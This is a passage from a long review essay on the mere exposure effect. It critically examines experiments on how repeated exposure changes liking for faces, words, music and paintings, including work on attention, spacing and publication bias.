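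Even so, the meta-analysis is hard to reconcile with the theories. If repetition bores people, it is not obvious why liking should fall for pictures but not for sounds. If people like familiar things because they are easier to take in, liking should level off rather than fall. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing model adequately accounts for their findings.

### Sequence, spacing and timing

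Bornstein found a clear effect for mixed items and no significant effect for one item repeated alone, as the salience account would predict. But mixing also gives people other items to compare each one with, and it separates the repeats, which may prevent boredom.

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree here, since Montoya and colleagues found an inverted U with both procedures. They may be compatible, though, because if liking for a single repeated item rises and then falls back, a comparison of few exposures with many can find no difference.

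Mrkva and Van Boven separated relative from absolute exposure by showing one group items 1, 3 or 9 times and another group items 9, 18 or 27 times. People liked an item they had seen 9 times better when it was the most frequent in their group than when it was the least frequent.

Palumbo, Di Domenico and colleagues (2021) tested the spacing of repetitions in *When twice is better than once*. In each of two experiments, 27 younger and 27 older adults rated items from 1 to 9 as each appeared for three seconds. The first experiment used invented words and the second used unfamiliar faces. Some items appeared twice in a row (massed repetition), while others returned after six different items, or about half a minute later. Among the spaced items, 50 per cent of invented words and 55 per cent of faces got a higher rating the second time, compared with 4 per cent of words and 3 per cent of faces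 repeated immediately.

Palumbo and colleagues attribute the difference to surprise. People expect an item they saw four seconds ago to be easy to take in. When the item returns after a gap, the ease is unexpected, and they interpret it as liking.

The difference between the two conditions is huge, but I doubt that it is all due to liking. Someone who has just rated a face 5 remembers the rating and repeats it. Half a minute and six faces later, she has partly forgotten it and may answer 4 or 6 even if her liking hasn't changed. Forgetting alone would therefore produce many rises among spaced items and few among massed ones. It would also produce about as many falls, but Palumbo and colleagues counted only rises. Their experiments also compare gaps of seconds, while the theories differ mainly in their predictions for gaps of days.

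Asking for a rating each time people see an item may itself change the result. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* contrasts two seemingly contradictory lines of research. In mere exposure studies, people usually see the items first and rate them later, and their liking rises. In studies of aesthetic fatigue, people rate the same items repeatedly, and their ratings fall. Berlyne found in 1970 that people preferred new items to familiar ones after a very repetitive sequence, but he mostly had them rate the items during the sequence. Giving an opinion each time may tire people in a way that hearing a song in the background does not.

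Bornstein found larger effects for exposures shorter than a second than for longer ones, and a delay between the exposures and the ratings tended to strengthen the effect. Most of the gain in liking came within the first 10 to 20 exposures.

Liking can stop growing after only two exposures. Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues ran three large online experiments for *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*. In the last, they showed people one invented food brand twelve times and another twice, and left a third out. Among people who later remembered correctly which of two brands had appeared more often, the brand shown twice scored 0.19 of a point higher than the unseen one on a nine-point scale, and the brand shown twelve times scored 0.15 higher.

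### Whether people need to notice

Several experimenters in the 1980s and 1990s thought they had shown that people can come to like things they never consciously saw, which would mean that exposure works without any judgment about the item. They flashed an item for a few milliseconds and immediately covered it with another image. People later rated these items as more pleasant than new ones, although they could not reliably tell which they had seen. In 1992, Bornstein and D'Agostino compared 5-millisecond flashes with 500-millisecond exposures. Liking rose with repetition in both cases, but more for the items that people had not recognised.

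Others could not repeat the finding that exposure increases liking for items people do not recognise. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and found no such effect. Ben Newell and David Shanks compared exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds. Liking rose only for the items people had seen longest and most often, which they also recognised best.

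Comparing short flashes with long exposures is flawed because the unseen items are also the ones shown briefly. If brief exposures have larger effects for some other reason, such as causing less boredom, the difference will wrongly appear to come from not seeing the items. Testing awareness afterwards is also flawed, because a person may see a shape clearly for an instant but forget it ten minutes later, and the experimenter will record her as never having seen it.

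de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, avoided both problems with a method called continuous flash suppression. Students wore glasses with one red and one green lens, so that each eye received a different picture. One eye received a shape while the other received rapidly changing coloured patterns. The patterns dominate what a person sees, so she usually misses the shape even though it is in front of her for a full second. For other shapes, the experimenters put the shape in both eyes, which made it visible for the same length of time. After each exposure the student pressed a key to report whether she had seen a shape. On eight trials there was no shape, which identified students who claimed to see one regardless.

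The first experiment tested 1,005 psychology students with meaningless outlines, each of which appeared 0, 1, 10 or 20 times. Liking rose slightly with exposure for outlines the students had seen, but not for unseen ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the difference between seen and unseen outlines was not statistically reliable among the 544 students who had complete results for both. The second experiment tested 240 students with faces. Liking rose clearly for seen faces but not at all for unseen ones, and the difference was statistically reliable.

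In the first experiment, 36 per cent of the students pressed a key to report seeing at least one shape that the method should have hidden, and in the second, 64 per cent did. A memory test at the end would not have identified any of them. Earlier experimenters who relied on such tests may therefore have counted people as unaware when they had seen the items.

De Zilva and colleagues had to discard a lot of data, and their decisive comparison rests on 65 of the 240 students. They also accept that flash suppression may block more of the brain's processing than a brief flash does, in which case nothing would have got through to change anyone's liking. I think their experiments make Bornstein and D'Agostino's claim that awareness weakens the exposure effect unlikely, but they do not rule out a small effect without awareness.

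Seeing an item repeatedly may not make people like it more if they ignore it. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* describes how widely procedures differ in the attention they require. Some experimenters ask people to memorise the items, others ask them to sort the items, and one pair of researchers put brand logos in the corner of ordinary lecture slides. In the paper's own experiments, rehearsing items mentally raised liking for them. Extra exposure cannot explain this, since students in the first main experiment saw every letter nine times, whether or not they had to keep it in mind.

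Remembering which item appeared more often also seems to matter. Van Dessel and colleagues asked people how many times they had seen each word or brand. Only those who correctly remembered which item they had seen more often gave it reliably higher liking ratings. This evidence is limited because the ratings of people with good and bad memories did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment also did not manipulate memory, so those who remembered better may have paid more attention.

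In *Mere exposure effect(s) in the context of explicit memory search* (Grybinas, Kantner and Dobbins, 2019), people judged whether they had met an item before and rated how pleasant it was. Their ratings were higher than usual for items they judged old and lower than usual for items they judged new. Ratings were also higher when they recalled an item's partner and lower when they failed to. Grybinas and colleagues conclude that finding what one is looking for in memory is pleasant. Liking could also partly influence the memory judgment, since a person who likes the look of a word may decide that she must have seen it.

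Merely being told how often something will appear can change how much people like it. Van Dessel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which they told people that one word would appear often and another rarely, but did not then show the words at those frequencies. People came to favour the word they expected to be common. Beliefs about frequency can therefore produce some of the effect usually credited to exposure. If this holds outside the laboratory, a chart position or a displayed play count may raise a listener's liking for a song before she has heard it.

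Telling people that they have seen something before can also weaken the effect of exposure on liking. In 1994 Bornstein and D'Agostino told some people that they had already seen every item they were about to rate, and told others that every item was new. Exposure increased liking less in the first group than in the second, as Bornstein and D'Agostino's attribution model predicts.

### Failures and small effects

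Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) hoped to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents beforehand. To check that the mere-exposure effect worked in older adults, they ran the four online experiments reported in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, each with about 50 people over 65 and 50 under 36. Each person saw 24 neutral faces up to seven times, for between a tenth of a second and a second, and judged the sex of each face to ensure they were looking. After 5 to 10 minutes on a questionnaire, they rated those faces and 24 new ones.

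Repetition did not raise liking in any of the four experiments, in either age group. Chow and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses. In every experiment, the results were at least 16 times more probable if repetition had no effect than under the alternative they tested. People rated younger faces higher than older ones, as in earlier research, so the procedure could detect differences in liking.

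Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like one stranger's face more than another's. Most of their participants also noticed that faces were repeating. They also raise the possibility of a "decline effect", in which an effect shrinks or vanishes as researchers test it on more people (Young, 2022, *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*).

Other results for faces are mixed. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*, people who had just meditated preferred faces they had seen before, but people in the control group did not, rating the old faces 4.27 and the new ones 4.30. De Zilva and colleagues, however, found a large effect for faces that students had consciously seen. *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices* reports difficulty replicating the effect with voices, which, like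 faces, identify people. But the four experiments in *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* found the effect consistently, whatever mood the experimenters had put people in.

| Experiment | People analysed | Items | Showings compared | Change in rated liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrkva and Van Boven, first | 100 | Characters, words, pieces of a painting | 9 with 0 | Up 0.58 on a seven-point scale |
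| de Zilva and colleagues, first, seen items | 842 | Outlines | 0 to 20 | Slight rise |
| de Zilva and colleagues, second, seen items | 188 | Faces | 0 to 20 | Clear rise |
| Van Dessel and colleagues, first and second | 1,940 | Invented words | 2 with 0, up to 12 with 1 | Up 0.13 on a nine-point scale |
| Van Dessel and colleagues, third | 956 | Invented brands | 0, 2 and 12 | Up 0.09 on a nine-point scale |
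| Chow and colleagues, all four | 379 | Faces | 0 to 7 | None |

The largest samples produced some of the smallest effects. In Van Dessel and colleagues' experiments, people rated the more frequent item higher by an average of only 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the difference between their two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 53 people in 100 prefer the frequent item and 47 prefer the other. On the same measure, the effect for seen outlines in de Zilva and colleagues' first experiment comes to about 0.08.

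The procedures may partly explain why the effects were small. Van Dessel and colleagues tested website visitors, who saw only two or three items and may not have cared much about them. De Zilva and colleagues thought their outlines were hard to tell apart. Van Dessel and colleagues also measured liking indirectly, by timing how quickly people sorted words when the word they had seen more often shared a key with pleasant words. That test showed a somewhat larger preference, of 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, so the small differences in ratings probably don't just reflect politeness towards the researchers.

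Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than failures, would also produce this pattern. If 30 people each rate frequent and infrequent items, the average difference must be at least 0.37 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true effect were 0.07 and journals printed only significant results, every published experiment of that size would report an effect at least five times too large. A meta-analysis that averaged those experiments would produce a precise estimate that was also at least five times too large.

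*Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* lists five published failures to find the effect and suggests that many more may be unpublished. This is only a suspicion, but it is a reason to treat Bornstein's .26 as an upper estimate for the typical experiment. It doesn't show that the effect is imaginary, because Zajonc's and Mrkva and Van Boven's results are too regular across different sets of items.

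Sample size also matters when interpreting experiments that failed to find an effect. An experiment would need about 1,600 people, each rating both kinds of item, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.07. Chow and colleagues planned their samples to detect small-to-medium effects, and the alternative hypothesis in their Bayes factors also allowed for effects of that size. Their results are therefore strong evidence against a moderate effect for faces, but little evidence for or against a tiny one.

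Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data, reduces the scope for selective reporting. Van Dessel and colleagues preregistered their third experiment, which found a reliable but very small rise in liking. *Headlines win elections* reports four preregistered experiments on voting. People browsed invented online newspapers to follow the share prices of five companies, while the headlines mentioned one of two politicians, Smith or Jones, much more often than the other. They then voted in an imaginary election, and exposure reportedly altered their votes. But someone might vote for the name she has seen more often because she assumes that newspapers cover important candidates, without liking him any better. A large preregistered replication in several laboratories, in which participants rated their liking and experimenters controlled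 both relative and absolute exposure, would settle much of the uncertainty, but none seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026.

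## Experiments with repeated music

Researchers disagree about whether people tire of music they hear repeatedly. In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert (2017) reviewed 57 studies from the previous 115 years and judged 50 compatible with an inverted U, five mixed and two incompatible. Montoya and colleagues found no such curve for sounds in a meta-analysis published the same year.

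Part of the disagreement comes from which studies each team counted. Chmiel and Schubert included studies that relate liking to complexity as well as studies that relate it to familiarity. If people hear ten pieces once each, from very simple to very complex, and prefer the ones in the middle, the result is an inverted U, but it isn't evidence about repetition. Montoya and colleagues looked only at how people's responses change with repeated exposure.

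Their result for sounds is also easy to overstate. Liking may keep rising, level off, or rise in some experiments and fall in others so that the changes cancel out in the average.

### What counts as an inverted U

Chmiel and Schubert used a "segmented" inverted U, which a study can match in whole or in part, because an experiment may cover only part of the curve. If liking for a song peaks at the fifteenth hearing, an experimenter who stops at ten will see only a rise, and one who starts with a song that everybody knows well may see only a fall. Hargreaves made a similar argument in 1984, describing the mere exposure effect as one part of a larger inverted U that appears when researchers sample familiarity properly. Many experimenters did stop early. In *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (2004), Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner counted about 20 published studies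 of repeated music from the previous century, only two of which used more than 20 hearings.

Few results can contradict the segmented curve, because a steady rise and a steady fall both fit it. Even Zajonc's logarithmic curve, which never turns down, would count as a match. The 50 compatible studies therefore can't show whether Zajonc or Berlyne was right about what happens after many hearings.

Even random numbers would often fit the segmented curve. Suppose an experimenter measures liking after one, five and ten hearings, and the three averages differ only by chance. The averages can come in six orders. Four of these rise, fall or peak in the middle, which fits the curve, and only the two with a dip in the middle do not. Chance alone therefore produces a match two times in three. With four measurements, 8 of 24 orders match, and with five, 16 of 120, or about 13 per cent. Requiring the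 differences to be statistically reliable would reduce the number of chance matches, but a study with three measurements is still a weak test.

Only fifteen studies in the review, about a quarter of the total, found the entire curve, according to Gold, Pearce and colleagues in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (2019). If all fifteen are among the 50, the other 35 found only part of it. Chmiel and Schubert accept that Berlyne's arousal explanation may have problems, but they defend the curve as a summary of the data. To make predictions from the curve, a researcher would need to know roughly where it peaks, and finding the peak takes experiments that continue after liking has stopped rising.

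### Close listening and background listening

Szpunar and colleagues repeated music past the peak in liking and compared close listening with background listening. In the second of three experiments, 40 students heard 15-second excerpts from recordings of composers such as Bach, Mozart and Tchaikovsky. Each student heard six excerpts in random order, two of them twice, two 8 times and two 32 times, for 84 plays in all. Half of the students named the instrument playing the melody each time. The other half heard the music quietly in the left ear while a Stephen King story played in the right, and they pressed buttons whenever the narrator said "the" or "and". Everyone then rated the six excerpts and six new ones from 1 to 7, first for liking and then for how sure they were that they had heard each one before.

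Among the students who listened closely, average liking peaked at 4.65 for the excerpts they had heard eight times. They liked the excerpts they had heard 32 times no better than new ones. Among the background listeners, liking rose with each increase in the number of hearings, up to 32.

The first and third experiments used short sequences of notes that followed no Western scale. Close listeners counted the notes in the first experiment and named the instrument in the third, as in the second.

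| Experiment | What people heard | Hearings | Liking among close listeners | Liking among background listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (50 students) | Sequences of 5 to 9 piano notes | 0, 4, 16, 64 | No change | Rose steadily |
| Second (40 students) | Orchestral recordings | 0, 2, 8, 32 | Peaked at 8, then fell to the level of new excerpts | Rose steadily |
| Third (60 students) | Sequences of 7 notes on six instruments | 0, 4, 16, 64 | Peaked at 4, with a small rise and a smaller fall | Rose steadily |

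Szpunar and colleagues found that liking fell most for the orchestral music and did not fall at all for the sequences of piano notes, even after twice as many hearings. If people tired of a piece once it seemed too simple, liking should have fallen soonest for the simplest music. The researchers suggest that liking may have to rise a lot before it can fall a lot, and that it never rose enough for the piano notes. They also acknowledge that the experiments differed in several ways besides complexity, so the comparison between them is tentative.

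The close listeners' memories provide a test of the fluency/attribution model, which implies that repetition should raise liking less once people recognise a piece. In the second experiment, close listeners most liked the excerpts they had heard eight times, even though they were already almost certain they had heard them, with an average rating of 6.55 out of 7. Between 8 and 32 hearings, their certainty had almost no room to rise but their liking fell by about a point, so recognition alone can't explain the fall. Szpunar and colleagues think that a listener enjoys learning how a rich piece of music fits together, then becomes bored when she has nothing left to learn.

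Close and background listeners may respond to repetition in the same way but at different speeds. Background listeners heard the music much more quietly, in one ear, while they were busy with something else, so 32 hearings may have been equivalent to only a few close ones. They might have tired of the music after 200. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody heard anything more than 32 times.

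The task may also have bored the close listeners. Two excerpts made up 64 of the 84 plays, so the students spent most of the session giving the same two answers. They could have come to associate some of their irritation with the music, which would be a case of evaluative conditioning. Someone who chooses to play a favourite record 32 times in an afternoon may react differently, even when listening just as closely.

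### Twenty-eight hearings over four weeks

Madison and Schiölde tried to make repeated listening more like ordinary life. Eight professional musicians rated the complexity of 80 instrumental excerpts, mostly pop, rock, jazz and world music, from the researchers' own record collections. The researchers then chose 40 excerpts, each 38 to 75 seconds long, with ten at each of four levels of complexity. Fifteen other people played all 40 once a day for about four weeks, wherever they liked, mostly while cooking, cleaning, driving or reading. They rated the excerpts at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings.

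Liking rose over the four sessions at every level of complexity. Madison and Schiölde were testing the idea that repetition makes listeners prefer more complex music, so they expected the complex excerpts to gain more than the simple ones, but the difference in gains was not statistically reliable. The listeners also rated how dull each excerpt was, and these ratings did not increase over the month, although they should have if repetition makes music seem simpler.

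Averages can hide a few people who tire early, so Madison and Schiölde also examined each listener's ratings. Four of the 15 showed a slight decline by the 19th or 28th hearing, almost always for the two simplest groups of excerpts. The largest decline was about one point on a ten-point scale, and none was statistically reliable. These four cases are only weak evidence that listeners tire of simple music first.

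Madison and Schiölde also used a regression to compare three influences on average liking. The standardized coefficient was 0.55 for how much people said they already listened to similar music, 0.46 for the number of hearings and 0.23 for complexity. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which liking changes when that influence rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. These coefficients are safer to use than the equation printed beside them, whose terms are probably mislabeled. In that equation, each extra hearing adds 1.013 points, so liking would rise by 27 points between the first hearing and the 28th on a ten-point scale.

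The coefficient for style familiarity is the largest of the three and the hardest to interpret. Familiarity with a style may have made the excerpts more enjoyable, as Madison and Schiölde conclude. But people also choose to listen to the kinds of music they like, so someone who enjoys jazz will report hearing a lot of it and rate a new jazz excerpt highly. The coefficient for the number of hearings doesn't have this problem, because the researchers set that number.

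The month-long study has a different problem, because its listeners rated no new excerpts at the end. If they had come to like this kind of instrumental music in general, or had become more generous with their ratings, their scores would have risen both for the 40 excerpts and for excerpts they had never heard. Szpunar and colleagues avoided this problem by including six new excerpts in the ratings. Ten unheard excerpts in the last session would have done the same here, and would also have shown how much of the extra liking extended to the style as a whole.

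The listeners were also an unusual group. Schiölde recruited people she knew who worked in music, and some of them brought in acquaintances. All of them had agreed to about 40 minutes of assigned listening every day, and she was in their homes when they gave their ratings. Politeness, or a wish to feel that the month had been worthwhile, could have raised the scores. Madison and Schiölde note that the excerpts people liked least at the start gained most. Exposure might have caused this, but some first ratings would have been low by chance and would have risen at the next session anyway.

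Despite these weaknesses, the result is hard to reconcile with a limit of about ten or twenty hearings. The listeners at home heard each excerpt for 18 to 35 minutes in total, compared with eight minutes for the most frequently played excerpts in Szpunar and colleagues' orchestral experiment. If people tired of music because of total exposure, the listeners at home should have tired first.

In the experiment, simple music kept its appeal as long as complex music did, which also counts against a commercial theory that Madison and Schiölde considered. The theory was that simple songs might appeal to many people immediately and then bore them quickly, which would suit record companies because they could keep selling replacements. However, four weeks is short compared with the life of a hit, and the researchers excluded singing, which is a large part of why most people like a pop song.

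### Music that people do not come to like

Chmiel and Schubert (2019), in *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, played 94 people five pieces in different styles, ten times each over three weeks. Preference rose in a straight line with familiarity. As Chmiel and Schubert say, this is consistent with a segment of the inverted U, but it is equally consistent with Zajonc's curve. Preference did follow an inverted U when compared with how complex or how unusual people found the music. Unusualness predicted preference better than complexity or familiarity did.

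The two pieces that people found most unusual received low ratings however often people had heard them. Chmiel and Schubert (2018), in *Emptying rooms*, had already looked for this pattern by playing one extreme piece and one moderately unusual piece once a week for three weeks. Only the ratings of the moderate piece were compatible with an inverted U. In 32 per cent of the individual records for the extreme piece, the ratings started near the bottom of the scale and stayed there.

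Three hearings are very few, and three ratings will often match a segmented curve by chance. A defender of Berlyne could say that the experiments were too short, because the extreme piece was so far beyond what these listeners could follow that their liking had barely begun to rise. In the earlier invented example, in which each hearing makes a song feel 10 per cent simpler, a song that starts at 40 on the scale of complexity would feel like a 29 after three hearings and a 14 after ten, and would need about 22 hearings to feel like a 4.

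The defence makes the theory harder to test, because any piece that doesn't become better liked can be said to need more hearings. The defence also has little practical value, since few people will sit through 22 hearings of something they hate. The floor in the ratings could also hide growing dislike caused by repetition, because a listener who has already given a piece the lowest possible score can't rate it lower the next week.

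### Repetition inside a piece

Repetition also occurs within a single hearing, as when a chorus returns in a song or a theme returns in a symphony. Freitas, Manzato and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Familiarity in Music Listening*, credit the music researcher Elizabeth Margulis with distinguishing repetition within a piece, across pieces and across hearings. A composer controls only the first. If repetition within a piece raises liking, a songwriter can give listeners some of the benefit of a second hearing during the first.

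Margulis tested the effect of repetition using music that contains very little of it. She took eight one-minute excerpts of solo pieces by the modernist composers Luciano Berio and Elliott Carter and made new versions by copying passages and inserting them again, without regard to whether the result made artistic sense. Listeners unfamiliar with such music found the versions with added repeats more enjoyable and more interesting than the originals, whether the repeat came immediately or later in the excerpt. When she questioned them afterwards, they hadn't realised that they had heard different versions of the same excerpts or that the amount of repetition varied.

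The originals and the altered versions contained the same material, which is good evidence that repetition caused the difference in ratings. Listeners may have enjoyed the repeated passages themselves, or the repeats may have made the whole excerpt easier to follow. Copying and pasting passages with no artistic aim was enough to raise the ratings, at least among people who didn't know the style.

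Touizrar, Knoll and Siedenburg (2021), in *Repetition and Aesthetic Judgment in Post-tonal Music for Large Ensemble and Orchestra* (post-tonal music abandons the major and minor keys), studied repetition that composers had written themselves. Sixty people heard roughly the first three minutes of 14 works: two traditional ones by Tchaikovsky and Grieg, six modernist ones from 1957 to 1968, and six from 1975 to 2001 in which composers had returned to clearer repetition. Listeners pressed the space bar whenever something seemed to repeat, then answered eight questions, including whether they liked the piece and whether they had heard it before.

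| Group of works | Strength of repetition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Modernist | −0.64 | −0.47 |
| Post-1970 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The scores in the table come from a statistical method that reduces many answers to a few underlying factors, and zero is roughly the average. The later works brought back much of the repetition that modernists had removed, and their repetition score did not differ reliably from that of the traditional works, but listeners still liked them much less. Among individual works, listeners heard a lot of repetition in a piece by Philippe Hurel but gave it one of the lower ratings for liking, while a piece by Henri Dutilleux with very little noticeable repetition did moderately well.

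Touizrar and colleagues conclude that repetition and preference are to some degree independent. Their statistical method overstates this independence, because the rotation they used keeps the factors uncorrelated whatever the listeners felt. The comparison between Hurel and Dutilleux is better evidence, though it involves only two pieces. No piece combined high preference with weak repetition, which suggests that some repetition helps, even if more of it doesn't guarantee that listeners will like a piece.

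Familiarity complicates the comparison with traditional music. The Tchaikovsky and Grieg excerpts were the only ones that listeners did not rate as unfamiliar, and the question about having heard a piece before contributed more to the preference factor than any other question. Some of the preference for these two works may come from years of hearing them, or others like them, rather than from the three minutes that the researchers played. Margulis avoided this problem by comparing each excerpt with an altered copy of itself.

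The effect of repeated hearings can also depend on how a piece is structured. Touizrar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard one-minute excerpts of tonal piano music several times. Some excerpts were intact, and others were patchworks of three 20-second passages by different composers. With repeated hearings, people liked the patchworks more and found them more coherent, but their ratings of the intact excerpts fell. One explanation is that an intact excerpt already makes sense on the first hearing, so listeners gain less from hearing it again. With a patchwork, repetition may give them time to find their own way of connecting the parts.

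### Surprise and uncertainty

If listeners tire of music because they have learned it, liking should depend on how well they can predict what comes next. Gold and colleagues tested this with a computer model that estimates the probability of each note in a melody. They trained it on about 900 folk songs and Bach chorale melodies so that its predictions would resemble those of someone who grew up with Western music. Like a listener, the model also learns from each melody as it plays.

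The model gives two numbers. The surprise of a note is

surprise = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave the note before it arrived. A note with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and a note with a probability of one sixteenth has a surprise of 4 bits. Uncertainty, or entropy, is the surprise that the model expects on average before it knows which note will come. If two notes are equally likely and no others are possible, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If eight are equally likely, it's 3 bits. A listener can therefore be certain and then surprised, or uncertain and then find that the most likely note arrives after all.

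In the first experiment, 43 people rated 55 melodies of about 30 seconds, played on a synthesized flute. Gold and colleagues left out every melody that a listener recognised. Liking followed an inverted U for both surprise and uncertainty. With surprise measured in standard deviations from the average melody, *z*, the curve was

liking = constant − 0.21*z* − 0.09*z*²

which peaks at *z* = −0.21/0.18, or about −1.2. The favourite melodies were therefore much more predictable than average. If surprise follows a bell curve, only about 12 per cent of melodies are more predictable than the peak, and over the rest of the range liking simply falls as surprise increases. The full curve accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation in liking, compared with 25.3 per cent for a straight line. The bend is statistically reliable, but a researcher who wanted to predict ratings would lose little by ignoring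 it.

Whether an experiment finds an inverted U between liking and predictability depends heavily on the choice of melodies. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning*, a curve and a straight line fitted the ratings about equally well, possibly because the melodies covered a narrow range. The other melodies in a session also affect people's ratings, but *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* reports that the inverted U remains when those other melodies change.

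In their second experiment, Gold and colleagues played 27 people 12 of the melodies seven times each, in the same order every time and with no breaks. The listeners rated their liking continuously. Liking fell from the first hearing to the seventh, but the inverted U between surprise and liking did not shift towards more surprising melodies as the listeners got to know them.

This result and those of Madison and Schiölde are hard to reconcile with the theory that repetition makes music seem simpler and so leads people to prefer more complex music. Two teams tested the prediction, one over about an hour and the other over four weeks, and neither found that preferences shifted this way. One possible reason is that listeners form expectations both from the melody itself and from other music they have heard. By the seventh hearing, a listener knows that the odd note is coming, but it still sounds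 odd because seven hearings haven't changed her sense of the style.

Vincent Cheung and colleagues (2019) applied the same two measures to chord sequences from pop songs. According to *Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression*, the most pleasurable chords were surprising ones when listeners were confident about what would come next, or expected ones when they were unsure. Gold and colleagues similarly found that people preferred more predictable melodies when uncertainty was high, although the statistical evidence for this interaction was borderline. Surprise isn't pleasant in itself, since *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* found that listeners' pleasure sometimes rose and sometimes fell at surprising moments in three complete pieces.

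Measures that compare one chord with the next also miss the effect of earlier chords. In the experiment in *Bodily maps*, people enjoyed a predictable, certain pair of chords more when the chords before it had also been predictable than when they had been surprising and uncertain.

Musical training seems to change which level of complexity people prefer, but not always in the same direction. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* (Witek, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reports an inverted U relationship between complexity and liking in both groups. Non-musicians liked simple chords most, while musicians gave their highest ratings to chords of medium and low complexity. In the first experiment by Gold and colleagues, listeners with more musical skill leaned slightly more towards predictable melodies. Chords and melodies are complex in different ways,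 so both findings may be right, but they make it risky to assume that experience always leads people to prefer more complex music.

### When liking falls

In experiments that played people the same pieces several times, liking sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The experiments differ in how many times people heard each piece, how far apart the hearings were, how closely people listened and when they rated the music.

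| Experiment | Hearings of each piece | Period | Attention | Ratings | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szpunar and colleagues, orchestral music | Up to 32 | One session | Close | Afterwards | Rose until 8 hearings, then fell |
| Szpunar and colleagues, orchestral music | Up to 32 | One session | Background | Afterwards | Rose |
| Gold and colleagues, melodies | 7 | One session | Close | During | Fell |
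| Madison and Schiölde, popular styles | 28 | About four weeks | Mostly background | At four of the hearings | Rose |

In both cases where liking fell, people listened closely and heard the repeats crowded into one session. The number of hearings doesn't explain the difference, since people tired of the flute melodies within seven hearings, while liking for the popular excerpts was still rising at 28. People who heard equally crowded repeats as background music did not tire of them, which suggests that crowding alone doesn't reduce liking. The experiments don't show whether close listening alone would, because the people who spread their listening over four weeks were also mostly doing something else as they listened. The two-factor theory predicts that gaps of a day between hearings would delay the fall.

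The most useful experiment still to be done would test whether people tire of music mainly because they listen closely or because the plays are crowded together. One group could listen closely to a piece 30 times in an afternoon while another listened just as closely once a day for 30 days, and both groups could rate some unheard pieces at the end. If the second group also tired of the music, attention would be the main cause, and daily background play would be a way to avoid boredom. If only the first group tired, the main cause would be crowding.

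Rating the music at every hearing may add to the fall in liking, as it may with pictures, and people who heard the flute melodies rated them each time. But people who listened closely to the orchestral excerpts rated them only at the end, and their liking also fell, so repeated rating can explain at most part of the fall.

Attention and crowding could also explain why Montoya and colleagues found no inverted U for sounds. Averaging both halves of Szpunar and colleagues' orchestral experiment would combine a curve that falls with one that keeps rising, so the fall would shrink or vanish. If many experiments with sound use background listening or few repeats, the average would show little tedium even though some listeners had tired of what they heard. This is a guess about what went into the average, but a researcher could check it by sorting the experiments by how closely people listened.

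Schoeller, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated exposure decreases aesthetic chills likelihood but increases intensity*, repeatedly exposed 58 people to material known to cause chills (shivers or goosebumps), a category that includes music, films and speeches. With repeated exposure, people were less likely to get chills, but the chills they did get were more intense. Part of this increase could have occurred because people with weak reactions stopped getting chills first, which would raise the average intensity even if nobody's reaction grew. Even then, the material would seem to have worn out if judged by how often people responded, but not if judged by how strongly they responded.

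Finally, liking has to rise before it can fall very far. In the experiments of Szpunar and colleagues, the pieces that lost the most liking were the ones that had gained the most, and the extreme music in Chmiel and Schubert's experiments had no liking to lose. A large gain does not always lead to a fall, however, since liking for the popular excerpts rose steadily for a month without falling back. The woman with her radio is much like those listeners. She hears her song once on most mornings, probably while getting dressed, and none of these experiments found a fall in liking under those conditions. If she bought the record and played it all Saturday, her listening would be closer to that of the students who had to name the oboe thirty times.

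## Repeated exposure to good and bad paintings

The experiments with music compared simple pieces with complex ones and ordinary pieces with strange ones, but none compared good music with bad. Researchers have made that comparison with paintings. If repetition makes people like almost anything more, it should increase liking for bad paintings about as much as for good ones. If it works by giving people time to see what is in a picture, they should come to like good paintings more and may come to like bad ones less.

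### How often books reproduce a painting

The psychologist James Cutting (2003) looked for effects of exposure that had built up over people's lives. He started from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his Impressionist friends' work and left it to the French state when he died in 1894. Cutting paired each of 66 pictures from this collection with another by the same artist, in a similar style, with a similar subject and usually from about the same time.

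He then estimated how often people might have seen each picture. Over 20 months, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, and several pictures appeared only twice.

Cutting used the count as a stand-in for how often a picture appears anywhere, including on posters and calendars, since hardly any student has read 980 art books. The number of Cornell's books on each artist correlated closely (.97) with the number of titles in an art history database. It did not correlate reliably with the number of web pages Google found in 2002, so the count may be a poorer guide to what students saw online.

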